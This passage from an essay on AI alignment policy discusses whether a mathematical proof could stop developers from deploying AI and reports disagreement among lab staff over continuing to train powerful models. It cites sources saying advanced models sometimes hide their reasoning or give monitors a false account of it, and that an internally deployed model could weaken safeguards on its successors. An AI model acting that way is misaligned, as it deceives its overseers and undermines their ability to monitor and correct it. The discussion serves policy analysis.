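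Von Wendt thinks a proof would help, but not decisively. In a fictional exchange he helped invent, a senator confronts a chief executive with the proof, and the executive answers that its assumptions don't apply to his company's system. The executive could well be right about most of the theorems published so far. A proof about one type of AI would also leave developers free to try another.

Another commenter on the post doubted that a developer who is 99.9% confident of alignment would stop because of a proof that nobody can be mathematically certain of it. The example above supports this, because in it a 0.1% credence in catastrophe justified immediate release. To change that decision, a proof would have to show that the developer's 99.9% is too high. The commenter added that if the public already refused to let anyone launch an AI without a mathematical guarantee, campaigners would mostly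 have won without the proof.

Governments whose credences range from 0.1% to 50% will disagree about whether to allow a system. Separate estimates can't resolve this, but a proof that covered every design could, if they all accepted it. It would also settle whether the answer is "not yet" or "never". Other measures don't require a proof, only that enough people think the danger is serious. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* suggests persuading leading researchers not to deploy misaligned AI, using public opinion to slow research, and putting diplomatic and economic pressure on countries that break the rules.

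### The division inside the laboratories

People who work on the most capable models already disagree about whether to keep training new ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who know about the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others doubt it and say the companies should stop training new models entirely. Mills doesn't report how many people hold each view, so the article is evidence of a serious division but not of which side is larger.

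Part of the disagreement may be about how well tests detect catastrophic flaws. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to "trick us successfully", and sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for monitors. Suppose two employees both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, with the payoffs in the example. If one thinks the tests would catch 90% of catastrophic flaws and the other thinks they would catch 60%, the first should want to keep testing and the second should want to stop.

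Staff are also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already using one such model heavily for coding and other work, but a company spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One reason, according to the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, is that a model inside the company could weaken the safeguards that its successors will face.

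Someone can want to stop training without thinking that alignment is impossible. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said that developers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behavior. If that is true, it is a strong reason not to build a much more capable system yet, even for someone who expects researchers to find a reliable method eventually.
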